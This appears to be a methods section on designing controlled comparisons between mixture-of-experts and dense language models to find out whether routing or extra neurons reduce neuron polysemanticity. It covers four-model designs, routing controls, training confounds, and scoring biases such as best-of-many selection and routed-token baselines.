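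After training on Wikipedia text, the expert model had a perplexity of 33.93, compared with 34.49 for the equal-computation dense model and 29.36 for the equal-parameter one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The expert model did slightly better than the first dense model and much worse than the second, which used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token as the expert model.

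The expert model's narrow win is uncertain. It averaged 34.22 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.25, but the dense figure comes from a single run. Two of the four other variants of the same router did slightly worse than the dense model. A conventional router with more parameters did better than all of them, at 32.76, so the result at equal computation also depends on the size of the router.

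The loss at equal parameters is more informative here than in Wael's study because both models have the same residual width and their neuron counts differ by only 9 percent. At this scale, leaving 99 percent of the neurons inactive on each token makes the model much less accurate. But Ternovtsii and Bilak compared perplexity, so we can't tell from their baselines whether it also makes the neurons less polysemantic.

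They also doubled each expert from one neuron to two, which raised perplexity to 34.92. That was one run, but it suggests that an expert model can have more neurons without being able to use them well.

### Duplicated features

One reason is that experts may learn the same features. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. In a Switch autoencoder, a router sends each input to one of several smaller autoencoders. Mudide and colleagues trained these on activity from the eighth layer of GPT-2 small and compared them with TopK autoencoders, a dense design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input.

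At equal computation, the TopK autoencoder had 24,576 features. The Switch autoencoders had two, four or eight experts of that size, for a total of up to 196,608 features, and they reconstructed the activity more accurately. At equal width, every autoencoder had 24,576 features in total, which the Switch versions divided among 16 to 128 experts. The Switch versions were then less accurate but needed far less computation. With eight experts, the loss of accuracy was negligible for the main vector that passes between layers and larger for the output of the feed-forward layers.

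Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicates by counting features whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another feature's. Essentially none in the TopK autoencoders met this threshold, but 5 to 10 percent of features in the Switch autoencoders did. Only one expert is active at a time, so a feature that occurs in all kinds of text needs a copy in each expert. Commenters on the forum version of *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* had expected this, and one suggested keeping one expert always active, as language models with shared experts do.

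Another commenter noticed that the training code appeared to compute every expert's features and then discard most of them. If so, the "equal computation" counts only what the design requires, and the training runs used more. Anyone reporting a match in computation should say whether it refers to what the design requires or what the training runs used.

Duplicate features can also distort interpretability scores. When Switch and TopK autoencoders had equal width, a language model that read descriptions of their features was better with Switch features than with TopK features at recognizing text that activated the feature, but worse at recognizing text that did not. Mudide and colleagues suspect the cause is duplicated common features, which are easy to detect but prone to false alarms.

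Near-exact copies of features reduce the usable width of a Switch autoencoder by up to a tenth, which is small compared with the fourfold or sixteenfold difference in neurons between many matched-active models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found more redundancy in *Beyond Redundancy*. When they repeated the comparison at equal computation, the Switch autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the TopK one but did not reconstruct the activity better. Their experts had only 768 features each, which may explain why the two studies disagree. They removed 99 percent of the redundancy by using at least two experts per input and changing the encoder. Language models usually use several experts per token, so they probably have less redundancy than autoencoders that use one.

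The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) averaged each expert's output and estimated how many independent directions the averages covered. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the estimate never exceeded about 65 percent of the number of experts. But the estimate also falls when some experts produce larger outputs than others, and two experts with similar average outputs can still contain different neurons.

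Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate classifier on the output of each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts to distinguish moral from neutral sentences, and 1,020 of the classifiers were more than 75 percent accurate. Every expert may have learned the distinction, or their input vector may already have contained it and each expert merely passed it on.

Because routing causes the duplication, an experimenter should not automatically correct for it. Matching nominal neuron counts measures the whole effect of dividing a layer into experts, including the neurons lost to copies. Shrinking the dense control to match only the expert model's distinct neurons would test only whether routing helps apart from the duplication it causes.

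### Silent neurons in active experts

Nominal counts of active neurons are also too high, because many neurons in a selected expert barely respond. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons in the selected experts of three released models by the strength of their gate activations and removed the weakest, without retraining. Performance changed little when they removed up to 60 percent of these neurons, and dropped substantially only when they removed more than 90 percent.

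Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-Expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, ran a similar test on six models with 1 billion to 397 billion parameters. They set the weakest neurons to zero until a model's average benchmark score fell to 95 percent of its original value. The share of neurons they could set to zero ranged from 26.5 percent in the smallest model, Granite-1B-A400M, to 89.3 percent in the largest, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Neurons in shared experts mattered more to accuracy than neurons in the experts chosen by the router, so even an exact count of active neurons gives equal weight to neurons of unequal importance.

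An average score can hide the damage from removing neurons, because a neuron that seems dispensable on most text may still be needed on some of it. When Park and colleagues silenced 60 percent of the routed neurons in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell only from 61.5 to 58.4 percent, but accuracy on the mathematical word problems of GSM8K fell from 90.6 to 76.0 percent. They traced such failures to a small number of tokens that are especially sensitive to the missing neurons.

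In one expert of the same model, about 55 percent of activations were within 0.003 of zero. The router picks eight experts of 512 neurons each, so 4,096 neurons are nominally active. If that expert is typical, only about 1,850 of them respond noticeably to a given token.

inneratom-ai found that dense neurons are often nearly silent too, but it used a different criterion from Park and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. To match the number of active neurons, an experimenter has to apply the same threshold to both models and count the neurons that exceed it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) cautions that whether a neuron looks monosemantic depends partly on the inputs, so the experimenter also has to run both models on the same text.

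The comparison also needs a rule for counting neurons that never respond. When Park and colleagues kept only the strongest 5 percent of activations in that 512-neuron expert, 284 neurons had no activations left in a sample of Wikipedia text. At that threshold, such neurons are neither monosemantic nor polysemantic. Including them in the total rather than excluding them lowers the share of neurons that count as monosemantic, so a difference between two models in the proportion of silent neurons could be mistaken for a difference in polysemanticity.

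## Control models that separate routing from size

To separate the effect of routing from that of extra neurons, an experimenter needs four models instead of two. Two have small feed-forward layers and two have large ones, and one model of each size has a router. All four should have the same residual width, depth, attention layers and vocabulary, and train on the same text.

### The four models

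Suppose the residual width is 512, the neurons have no gates, and the router sends each token to two of eight experts. Each neuron then has 2 × 512 = 1,024 weights, and the router has 512 × 8 = 4,096. The table gives the counts for one layer, excluding biases. The scores in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Model | Total neurons | Active neurons | Total weights | Active weights | Features per neuron (invented) |
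|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 | 4.0 |
| Wide dense | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 | 2.5 |
| Small expert (8 × 256) | 2,048 | 512 | 2,101,248 | 528,384 | 3.6 |
| Large expert (8 × 1,024) | 8,192 | 2,048 | 8,392,704 | 2,101,248 | 2.0 |

The usual matched-active comparison is between the small dense model, which scores 4.0, and the large expert model, which scores 2.0. The wide dense model and the small expert model provide two ways to split this gap of 2.0 between routing and extra neurons. Widening the small dense layer lowers the score by 1.5, to 2.5, and adding a router to the wide layer lowers it by another 0.5. In the other order, adding a router to the small layer lowers the score by 0.4, and the extra neurons then lower it by 1.6. Routing therefore accounts for 0.4 to 0.5 of the gap, or 20 to 25 percent.

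The two estimates differ because routing and size interact, with the router having a slightly larger effect in the large layer than in the small one. If the effects added up, the large expert model would score 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 2.1 instead of 2.0. The extra 0.1 reduction appears only when a model has both a router and the extra neurons, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Reporting both estimates is better than averaging them.

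The apparent size of the interaction depends on the scale. In percentages, the router reduces the small layer's score by 10 percent and the large layer's by 20 percent, so its effect appears to double. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Interactions are also harder to detect than the main effects. Suppose scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each model has three seeds. The difference between two models then has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.08, so a routing effect of 0.5 would be easy to detect. The interaction combines all four models' averages, so its standard error is 0.1 × √(4/3) ≈ 0.12, which is larger than the interaction. Even sixteen seeds per model would only reduce the standard error to 0.05.

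"Routing" also covers several changes. In the small layer, the router cuts the number of active neurons from 2,048 to 512. Restoring the missing neurons would require either picking all eight experts, in which case the router would switch nothing off, or making the experts larger, which would raise the total number of neurons. So the 0.4 to 0.5 is the joint effect of having fewer active neurons, selecting them in blocks, learning which tokens go to which block, and rescaling each block by its router weight.

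### What similar comparisons found for perplexity

The published comparisons closest to this design measured perplexity, not polysemanticity, but they show how much a wide dense control can change the conclusion. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023) trained all four kinds of model on Wikipedia text with a residual width of 412. Their expert models used four experts per token, each with 128 neurons.

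| | About 2,050 total neurons | About 16,400 total neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 11.81 | 10.03 |
| Expert, 512 active neurons | 11.59 | 10.37 |

Routing improved perplexity in the small layer and worsened it in the large one. (The paper also reports a perplexity of 11.71 for the small expert model, which would still be an improvement.) But both expert models had 512 active neurons, so the active fraction fell from 1/4 to 1/32 as the layer grew. The reversal could come from the sparser routing instead of the larger size. Keeping the active fraction at 1/4, as in the design above, avoids this problem.

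The same experiment shows why residual width has to stay fixed. Csordás and colleagues first compared the large expert model with a dense model of similar total size but a residual width of 1,024. The dense model reached 9.46, which was 0.91 better than the expert model. Holding the residual width at 412 reduced the dense model's lead to 0.34.

Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, trained dense models based on GPT-2 small with feed-forward layers of one, two and four times the normal width. Their main expert model had four full-size experts and used two per token, so it matched the double-width model in active neurons and the quadruple-width model in total neurons. On multilingual Wikipedia, the perplexities were 10.83 for double width, 10.07 for quadruple width and 9.91 for the expert model. Going from double to quadruple width lowered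 perplexity by 0.76, so width alone accounts for 82 percent of the 0.92 gap between the double-width model and the expert model. On English web text, it accounts for 96 percent of the gap.

When the router picked only one expert per token, the expert model did worse than the quadruple-width dense model on both datasets. Even the direction of the routing effect can therefore depend on how many experts the router picks. Fan and colleagues had the resources for only one run per model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

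### Controls that take routing apart

If the wide dense and large expert models differ in polysemanticity, further controls can show which part of routing is responsible.

| Control | Compare with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wide dense layer that keeps only its top 2,048 neurons per token | Wide dense | The effect of silencing neurons, without experts |
| The same layer | Large expert | The effect of having a router choose neurons in blocks |
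| Large expert layer with a fixed router | Large expert | The effect of learning which tokens go where |
| Wide dense layer cut into eight experts after training | Wide dense | The effect of switching off blocks without changing any neuron's weights |
| 32 experts of 256 neurons, eight per token | Large expert | The effect of block size |

#### Sparsity without experts

Like the model in *Sparse Transformer*, a top-k dense layer has no router and keeps only the k most active neurons for each token. With 8,192 neurons and k = 2,048, it has the same number of total and active neurons as the large expert layer, but any combination of neurons can be active together. It saves less than half of the layer's computation because it must compute every neuron to find the most active ones.

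In Csordás and colleagues' larger model, keeping 128 of 4,110 neurons lowered perplexity from 9.46 to 9.26. They suggest, but did not test, that the limit reduces interference between features. *Sparse Transformer* measured interpretability and found a clear gain over a dense model of equal width. Some of the apparent effect of routing may therefore come from sparsity in general. An expert model of the same width would show how much of the gain remains when a router chooses whole blocks of neurons.

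This control can have no effect when the model uses ReLU. In Csordás and colleagues' smaller dense model, which used ReLU, fewer than 200 of 2,053 neurons were non-zero on an average token. If the same proportion fired in the example's wide layer, fewer than 800 of its 8,192 neurons would be non-zero, and keeping the top 2,048 would change nothing. With ReLU, the limit should instead match the number of neurons that fire in the large expert model. With GELU, which seldom returns exactly zero, the nominal limit of 2,048 works.

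*Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (2023) connects top-k layers with expert layers by varying block size while keeping 4,096 neurons active. With blocks of 4,096 neurons, choosing the most active block gave a perplexity of 15.56, and assigning blocks at random gave 15.75. With the smallest blocks tested, the figures were 14.69 and 15.35, so the selection method mattered much more when blocks were small.

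#### Experts without a learned router

A control model can keep the experts but replace the learned router with a fixed rule. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) used a lookup table, set before training, to assign each vocabulary entry to one expert. The word "bank" therefore goes to the same expert in every sentence. To match a router that picks two of eight experts, an experimenter could assign each vocabulary entry a fixed pair.

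Roller and colleagues replaced one layer of a dialogue model with 64 experts and tried several routing rules. The original dense model had a perplexity of 24.90.

| How the layer assigns tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| By vocabulary entry, balanced to even out the load | 23.16 |
| By vocabulary entry, spreading similar tokens over different experts | 23.17 |
| By vocabulary entry, at random | 23.22 |
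| Learned router | 23.65 |
| By vocabulary entry, grouping similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

Randomly assigning each vocabulary entry to an expert worked better than the learned router. Assigning tokens by position did slightly worse than the dense model, even though the layer had 64 times as many neurons. Extra neurons in experts can therefore be worthless if tokens are divided without regard to their content. The advantage of random assignment over learned routing also depends on vocabulary size. On Wikipedia text, random assignment was slightly ahead with 8,000 entries and behind with 268,000.

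Fixed rules would also test Herbst and colleagues' explanation for interpretable experts, which is that the router acts as a filter that gives each expert a related subset of tokens. Any division of the vocabulary is a filter of some kind, because a neuron cannot fire on tokens that never reach its expert. The two rules based on similarity would test whether it matters that the tokens are related. One gives each expert related tokens and the other gives it unrelated ones, with the same number of neurons and roughly the same number of tokens per expert. If relatedness matters, neurons should be less polysemantic under the first rule.

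A router frozen at its random initial weights is a weaker control, because it chooses experts based on the token's vector, which earlier layers can learn to move towards a suitable expert. In Fan and colleagues' models, a frozen router did about as well as a learned one, with perplexities of 9.81 and 9.91 on multilingual Wikipedia. When they drew new random router weights at every training step, perplexity rose to 11.75. The experts needed to keep receiving similar inputs, but the router did not have to learn.

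*Self-Routing* (2026) reviews a disagreement over whether learned routing is worthwhile and cites evidence that a trainable router has an advantage over routing that ignores the data. This is compatible with the success of frozen routers, which still respond to the data.

In Ternovtsii and Bilak's models with one-neuron experts, the learned router helped. Perplexity was 33.93 with the learned router, 35.03 with a frozen router, and 36.04 with assignment by position. Both fixed rules did worse than the dense model with only 12 neurons per layer. These are single runs, but the gaps between learned and fixed routing are at least four times the variation between seeds.

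No published study appears to have measured the polysemanticity of individual neurons under hashed or random routing. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close by comparing the interpretability of two routers, but both were learned, and it scored whole experts rather than individual neurons. It found that the more transparent router made experts easier to inspect but not more specialized.

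#### Experts cut from a trained dense layer

An experimenter can also add routing after training. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) divided the feed-forward layers of trained T5 language models with ReLU neurons into experts of 32 neurons. They put neurons that often fire together into the same expert, then trained a small router to predict which experts would be most active. The models kept more than 95 percent of their original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of their feed-forward weights.

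Reordering a layer's neurons does not change what the layer computes, as long as their input and output weights move with them. When the router picks an expert, the neurons in that expert therefore have the same values as before the layer was divided, and all other neurons are set to zero. Any change in polysemanticity comes from switching neurons off, since their weights are unchanged.

Suppose a neuron responds to both LaTeX and German text. If the new router never picks its expert for German, the neuron will respond only to LaTeX in the converted model. Its score improves even though its weights haven't changed. This is a real effect of routing, because the neuron no longer affects how the model handles German, but it is different from a neuron learning to represent one feature during training.

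If the converted model scores the same as the large expert model, training with a router has probably added little. If the large expert model scores better, its neurons have adapted to routing. Training the converted model further would show how quickly they adapt. Yang and colleagues also initialized experts from dense weights in their chess study, but for a different purpose.

Random groupings provide a further check. Zhang and colleagues used one as a baseline, and *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) replaced each step of its conversion with a random version. After further training, the model reached 58.6 percent accuracy with random expert extraction, compared with 75.4 percent when the method grouped inputs by similarity. Both studies judged their conversions by task performance, so their results do not show how conversion affected polysemanticity.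 In the eight-expert example, the blocks would have 1,024 neurons instead of 32, so the conversion would probably reduce performance more.

#### Many small experts or few large ones

An experimenter can change the size of the experts while keeping the total and active neurons fixed. For example, a model can use eight experts of 1,024 neurons with two active per token, 32 experts of 256 with eight active, or 128 experts of 64 with 32 active. Each version has 8,192 total neurons and 2,048 active neurons per token. The router can choose among 28 pairs of experts in the first version and about 10.5 million combinations of eight in the second.

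Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, call this variable granularity, G, the width of the standard feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. From more than 100 training runs, they fitted the loss L as

L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147,

where N is the number of parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, and D is the number of training tokens. Increasing G from 1 to 16 lowers the bracket from 20.2 to about 18.5, so the part of the loss due to limited model size falls by about 8 percent. Smaller experts therefore improve performance without adding neurons, although the gains diminish and the router grows.

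Csordás and colleagues found that, in their small model, dividing the 512 active neurons among more experts lowered perplexity only up to a point. Perplexity was 11.90 with one expert of 512 neurons, 11.59 with four of 128, and 11.63 with eight of 64.

At the extreme, each expert is one neuron. The router then chooses individual neurons, much as a top-k layer does, but it needs 512 weights for each neuron. In the example, the router adds 4.2 million weights, half as many as the experts have. The model then has more weights in total than the wide dense model, even though both have the same number of neurons.

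One-neuron experts are not automatically monosemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, call theirs "monosemantic by construction" because each reads along one direction and writes along one direction, but so does a dense neuron. They inspected the ten words that each of their 8,192 neurons promoted most, and judged about 15 percent of the neurons clearly monosemantic and 65 percent moderately polysemantic. They placed the rest in categories such as neurons that absorb very common tokens.

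Ternovtsii and Bilak give no such count for a dense model or a fixed router, so we cannot tell from the 15 percent what routing contributed. But they have already trained suitable models for *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, including a dense one with nearly the same number of neurons. Inspecting those models in the same way would be an easy first test.

### Making the training comparable

All the models should be trained on the same text in the same order, with several random seeds for each. Each design needs its own seeds because the variation between seeds in one design is a poor guide to the variation in another. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's work, the standard deviation of perplexity across three seeds was about eight times as large for one router design as for another.

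The starting weights should also match, because they can affect which neurons become polysemantic. Developers often scale an expert's initial weights based on the expert's size. Csordás and colleagues found that this raised perplexity to 11.80, from 11.59 with the scale for the full layer. Since an expert layer is a wide layer divided into blocks, the experimenter can give the wide dense and large expert models exactly the same initial neurons.

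#### Load balancing

Without load balancing, the router in Wael's small model soon sent nearly all tokens to one expert in most layers. Load balance needs its own check because this kind of imbalance may not show up in the loss. When Fan and colleagues routed whole sequences without a balancing term, some layers came to rely on a few experts, but perplexity was 10.67 with or without the term.

One way to report the imbalance is an effective number of experts, exp(−Σ fⱼ ln fⱼ), where fⱼ is expert j's share of all the router's choices. Equal use of eight experts gives 8. If two experts each receive 40 percent of the choices and the other six share the remaining 20 percent, the result is about 4.1. By this measure, the layer's 8,192 neurons are equivalent to about half that number used evenly.

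The strength of the balancing term also matters. The perplexity of Roller and colleagues' learned router ranged from 23.65 to 24.80 depending on this strength, so the experimenter should try more than one value and check that the polysemanticity results hold.

#### Tokens seen by each expert

When the router spreads tokens evenly across the experts, each neuron in the large expert model learns from a quarter (k/E) of the training tokens, or about 500 million if all the models train on 2 billion.

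To test whether unequal exposure to training tokens matters, the experimenter can train another wide dense model on 500 million tokens. This model needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint taken a quarter of the way through the longer run would come from a point when the learning rate was still high. If the two dense models have similar scores, unequal exposure is unlikely to explain the difference from the expert model. If their scores differ, the experimenter should report the routing effect relative to each.

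Differences in exposure between experts in the same model are also worth reporting, although they don't necessarily predict polysemanticity. In Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models, experts with one monosemantic feature and experts with two both processed about 9.6 percent of inputs.

#### Repeated text

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained expert and dense models with equal active parameters on a fixed number of tokens, reducing the amount of unique text so that it repeated more often. At 80 million active parameters, eight repetitions did little harm to dense models. Expert models began to degrade at four repetitions and were worse than dense models at 32.

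The damage depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters was damaged roughly as much as expert models with similar totals. A wide dense control should therefore reduce this confound, which remains when models are matched on active parameters.

Repetition also made experts more specialized. Jha and colleagues removed one expert at a time and measured how much the loss rose. With 32 repetitions, the rise was 1.1 times as large as with unique text in models with 16 experts, and 2.3 times as large in models with 128. They did not measure polysemanticity, but specialization caused by memorizing repeated text could easily be mistaken for a normal effect of routing. The safest choice is to train on text without repetition. Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated their text about 14 times, so their models would need to be checked for specialization caused by repetition.

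Jha and colleagues also found that routing settles early. In one model with 64 experts, about 60 percent of tokens kept the same top expert between checkpoints after a tenth of training, and more than 95 percent did by the end. If the dataset is repeated, an expert may therefore train on the same small part of it each time. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the overfitting and the specialization, so all the models should use the same amount.

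### When the wide dense model has a lower loss

The wide dense model uses four times as much feed-forward computation per token as the large expert model, so it will often reach a lower loss. It may then represent features that the expert model has not learned, which could make the dense model's neurons more polysemantic. In that case, researchers would mistake the effect of learning fewer features for a benefit of routing.

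The experimenter should keep the dense model's size fixed and compare it with the expert model twice, once after equal training and once at equal loss. To match the loss, the experimenter trains several wide dense models for different lengths of time and uses the one whose loss is closest to the expert model's.

Suppose the wide dense model scores 2.5 features per neuron after full training and 2.3 in a shorter run that matches the expert model's loss, while the expert model scores 2.0. The estimated routing effect is then 0.5 at equal training and 0.3 at equal loss. Both estimates are positive, so either would support the conclusion that routing helps. If the shorter run scored 2.0 instead, the apparent benefit of routing could come entirely from the difference in what the models had learned.

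Models with equal loss can still learn different features, and a wide dense model stopped early to match the expert model's loss has also seen less text. Researchers can check the result by instead training the expert model for longer, if it can reach the fully trained dense model's loss. If the two comparisons give estimates of routing's effect with opposite signs, it remains unclear whether routing reduces polysemanticity.

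### Interpreting the results

The table shows how to interpret the main patterns. "High" means about as polysemantic as the small dense model, and "low" means clearly less so.

| Wide dense | Small expert | Large expert | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | Extra neurons explain the matched-active gap. |
| High | Low | Low | Routing explains it. |
| High | High | Low | Extra neurons help only when there is a router. |
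| Intermediate | Intermediate | Low | Both contribute. |
| Low | Low | Low | Either is enough, or the measure cannot register further improvement. |
| Low | High | Intermediate | Extra neurons help, but routing loses part of the benefit. |
| Low | Higher than small dense | Low | Extra neurons explain the gap, and routing harms a layer with few active neurons. |
| High | High | High | There is no gap to explain, or the measure is too insensitive to find it. |

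A matched-active comparison is especially misleading when the large expert model's polysemanticity falls between that of the two dense models, which duplicated features could cause. Routing would then appear to reduce polysemanticity, but comparison with the wide dense control would show that it increases it.

If the large expert model is less polysemantic than the wide dense one, the top-k layer should be tested next. If the top-k layer scores as well as the expert model, sparsity without experts is enough to explain the benefit. If it does not, a fixed router that hashes tokens can show whether the assignment of tokens to experts has to be learned. If hashed and learned routing score the same, dividing the tokens is enough. If only learned routing helps, the converted dense layer can show whether the router merely hides some of a neuron's responses or changes what the neuron learns.

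If an experimenter cannot train all four models, the wide dense control is the most useful addition to an existing matched-active comparison. It needs four times as much feed-forward computation per token as the small dense model, the most of the four. The large expert model needs about as much as the small dense model, and the small expert model needs about a quarter as much. Without the small expert model, the experimenter can still measure the effect of routing in the large layer, but not the interaction between routing and size.

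## Choosing a measure that does not favour the larger model

The four-model design needs a score for polysemanticity. Some scores improve simply because a model has more units to choose from, or because its test is easier. Expert models usually have both advantages, so a carelessly chosen measure tends to produce the result the experimenter expects.

### Two common ways to score neurons

The method called k-sparse probing tests how well a few neurons predict a chosen concept. An experimenter labels tokens as showing the concept (y = 1) or not (y = 0) and records each neuron's activation hⱼ. The neurons are then ranked by how much their average activation differs between the two groups:

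aⱼ = |E[hⱼ | y = 1] − E[hⱼ | y = 0]|.

A simple classifier predicts the label from the top k neurons alone. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that show the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's tokens that the classifier flags).

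*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al.) explains how to interpret a neuron's precision and recall. High recall with low precision can mean that the neuron is polysemantic or that its feature is broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that the feature is narrower than the label. If a single neuron scores poorly but several together score well, the cause may be superposition, or the concept may be a union of narrower features. For example, a model could represent "athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport.

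Even a high score for one neuron doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron fires on every LaTeX token and on 2 percent of all other tokens. On a test set that is half LaTeX, its F1 is 0.99. If LaTeX makes up 1 percent of ordinary text, its F1 on that text is only 0.50, and about two thirds of its activations are on other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest.

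Automated neuron description starts from the neuron instead of the concept. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe a neuron from text that activates it. A language model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and they scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual values. Many later studies use a simpler test, predicting only whether a given passage activates the neuron.

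OpenAI reported that these scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and also when the model under study had a different activation function. A comparison should therefore use the same model to write all the descriptions, and the models being compared should have the same activation function.

The choice of passages also affects how polysemantic a neuron appears. Of the 20 passages that most activated a polysemantic compound-word neuron studied by Gurnee and colleagues, 16 contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". A description based on those passages would make the neuron look monosemantic. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard, that a neuron should activate on every input its description covers and on no others.

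*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring neuron descriptions by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or adding extra ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. F1 and ordinary correlation passed, but scores based only on strongly activating inputs failed, as did scores based on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. The paper also recommends using separate data for writing descriptions and scoring them.

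### The best of many units

Studies often report the best score among many candidates. For example, Herbst and colleagues report the score of the best layer for each concept in dense models, and of the best expert in expert models. A dense model with 32 layers therefore has 32 candidates, while an expert model with 16 layers of 64 experts each has 1,024.

Suppose that n candidates are equally good and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let Xᵢ be the noise in candidate i's score. For any positive number t,

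exp(t·E[max X]) ≤ E[exp(t·max X)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(t·Xᵢ)] = n·exp(σ²t²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max X] ≤ (ln n)/t + σ²t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). So the best score exceeds the true one on average by at most 2.6σ with 32 candidates and 3.7σ with 1,024. If the candidates are independent, the average excess is about 2.1σ and 3.2σ, respectively.

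Experts also tend to have noisier scores, because each one receives only some of the test tokens. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.80. Testing the dense layers on 1,250 tokens gives σ ≈ 0.011, while testing each expert on an eighth of those tokens gives σ ≈ 0.032. The highest-scoring dense layer would then score about 0.82 and the highest-scoring expert about 0.90.

Choosing candidates on one set of text and scoring them on another removes this excess. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this for individual units, selecting them using only the training data. An experimenter should choose the expert and the layer the same way.

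Having more candidates has a second effect, which separate data cannot remove. Units differ in how well they really predict a concept, so the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one, even if the typical unit is the same. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on a language model's activity. In one version, each unit read along a fixed random direction. The best single unit still predicted concepts with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that the number of units alone can inflate probing scores.

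Other results suggest that the effect can be small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared autoencoders with widths from 16,000 to 1 million units and found that width hardly affected probing scores, though smaller ones did very slightly better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested neurons against transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using many rarely active units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron averaged 0.883 over 113 tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The best transcoder unit averaged 0.843, and a transcoder four times as large did no better, at 0.839. Since the size of the effect varies so much, measuring it in each experiment is safer than assuming it.

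One way to avoid favouring the larger model is to draw equal-sized random samples of units from each model, repeat the search in each sample, and average the results. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses random draws for a related purpose, comparing neurons selected to detect factual errors with equally many random neurons from the same layers. The advantage of the selected neurons shrinks as both groups grow, because a few hundred random neurons already contain much of the same information. Probes that use few neurons (a small k) are therefore more informative about individual neurons.

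Sampling can leave out the only neuron dedicated to a feature. If a layer has 8,192 neurons and the experimenter draws 2,048 at random, this happens three times in four. The best scores in the sample would then understate how many features have a dedicated neuron. The wide dense control avoids this problem because it has as many neurons as the expert model, so the experimenter can search them all. If the search also picks the best expert, the experimenter should divide the dense neurons into random groups the size of an expert, so that both models have the same number of candidates.

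Another remedy is to average over neurons instead of taking the best one for each concept. The experimenter picks several hundred neurons at random, tests each against the same list of concepts, and counts the concepts it responds to. The average count measures how polysemantic a typical neuron is, while the best-neuron score measures how many concepts have a good neuron. Extra neurons can improve one measure without improving the other, as in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks.

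As a further check, the experimenter randomly reassigns the concept labels and repeats the whole search, including the choice of neuron, expert and layer. The resulting score is what the search achieves by chance, when the labels have no real relationship to the neurons' activations.

### Tests limited to routed tokens

Herbst and colleagues probe each expert only on the tokens the router sends to it. This can make the test easier because the router may already have done much of the sorting.

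Let p be the share of an expert's tokens that show the concept. A classifier that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

A classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 when the fraction of positive tokens, p, is 0.5, and 0.95 when p is 0.9. Routing can easily unbalance a test set that has equal numbers of positive and negative tokens. Suppose the set contains 2,500 LaTeX tokens and 2,500 others, and the router sends an expert 900 of the LaTeX tokens and 100 of the others. Then p is 0.9 for that expert but still 0.5 for the dense model, so the dense model's baseline score is 0.28 lower, whatever its neurons detect.

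One correction is to report the gain over the always-yes score b as a share of the possible gain, (F1 − b)/(1 − b). This share is 24 percent for an expert neuron with an F1 of 0.96 at p = 0.9 and 55 percent for a dense neuron with an F1 of 0.85 at p = 0.5, so the dense neuron ranks higher despite its lower F1.

Rebalancing the expert's tokens also works, but here it would leave only 100 of each kind and make the score noisier. The remaining tokens could be unusually easy or hard to tell apart, so the dense model should be tested on the same ones.

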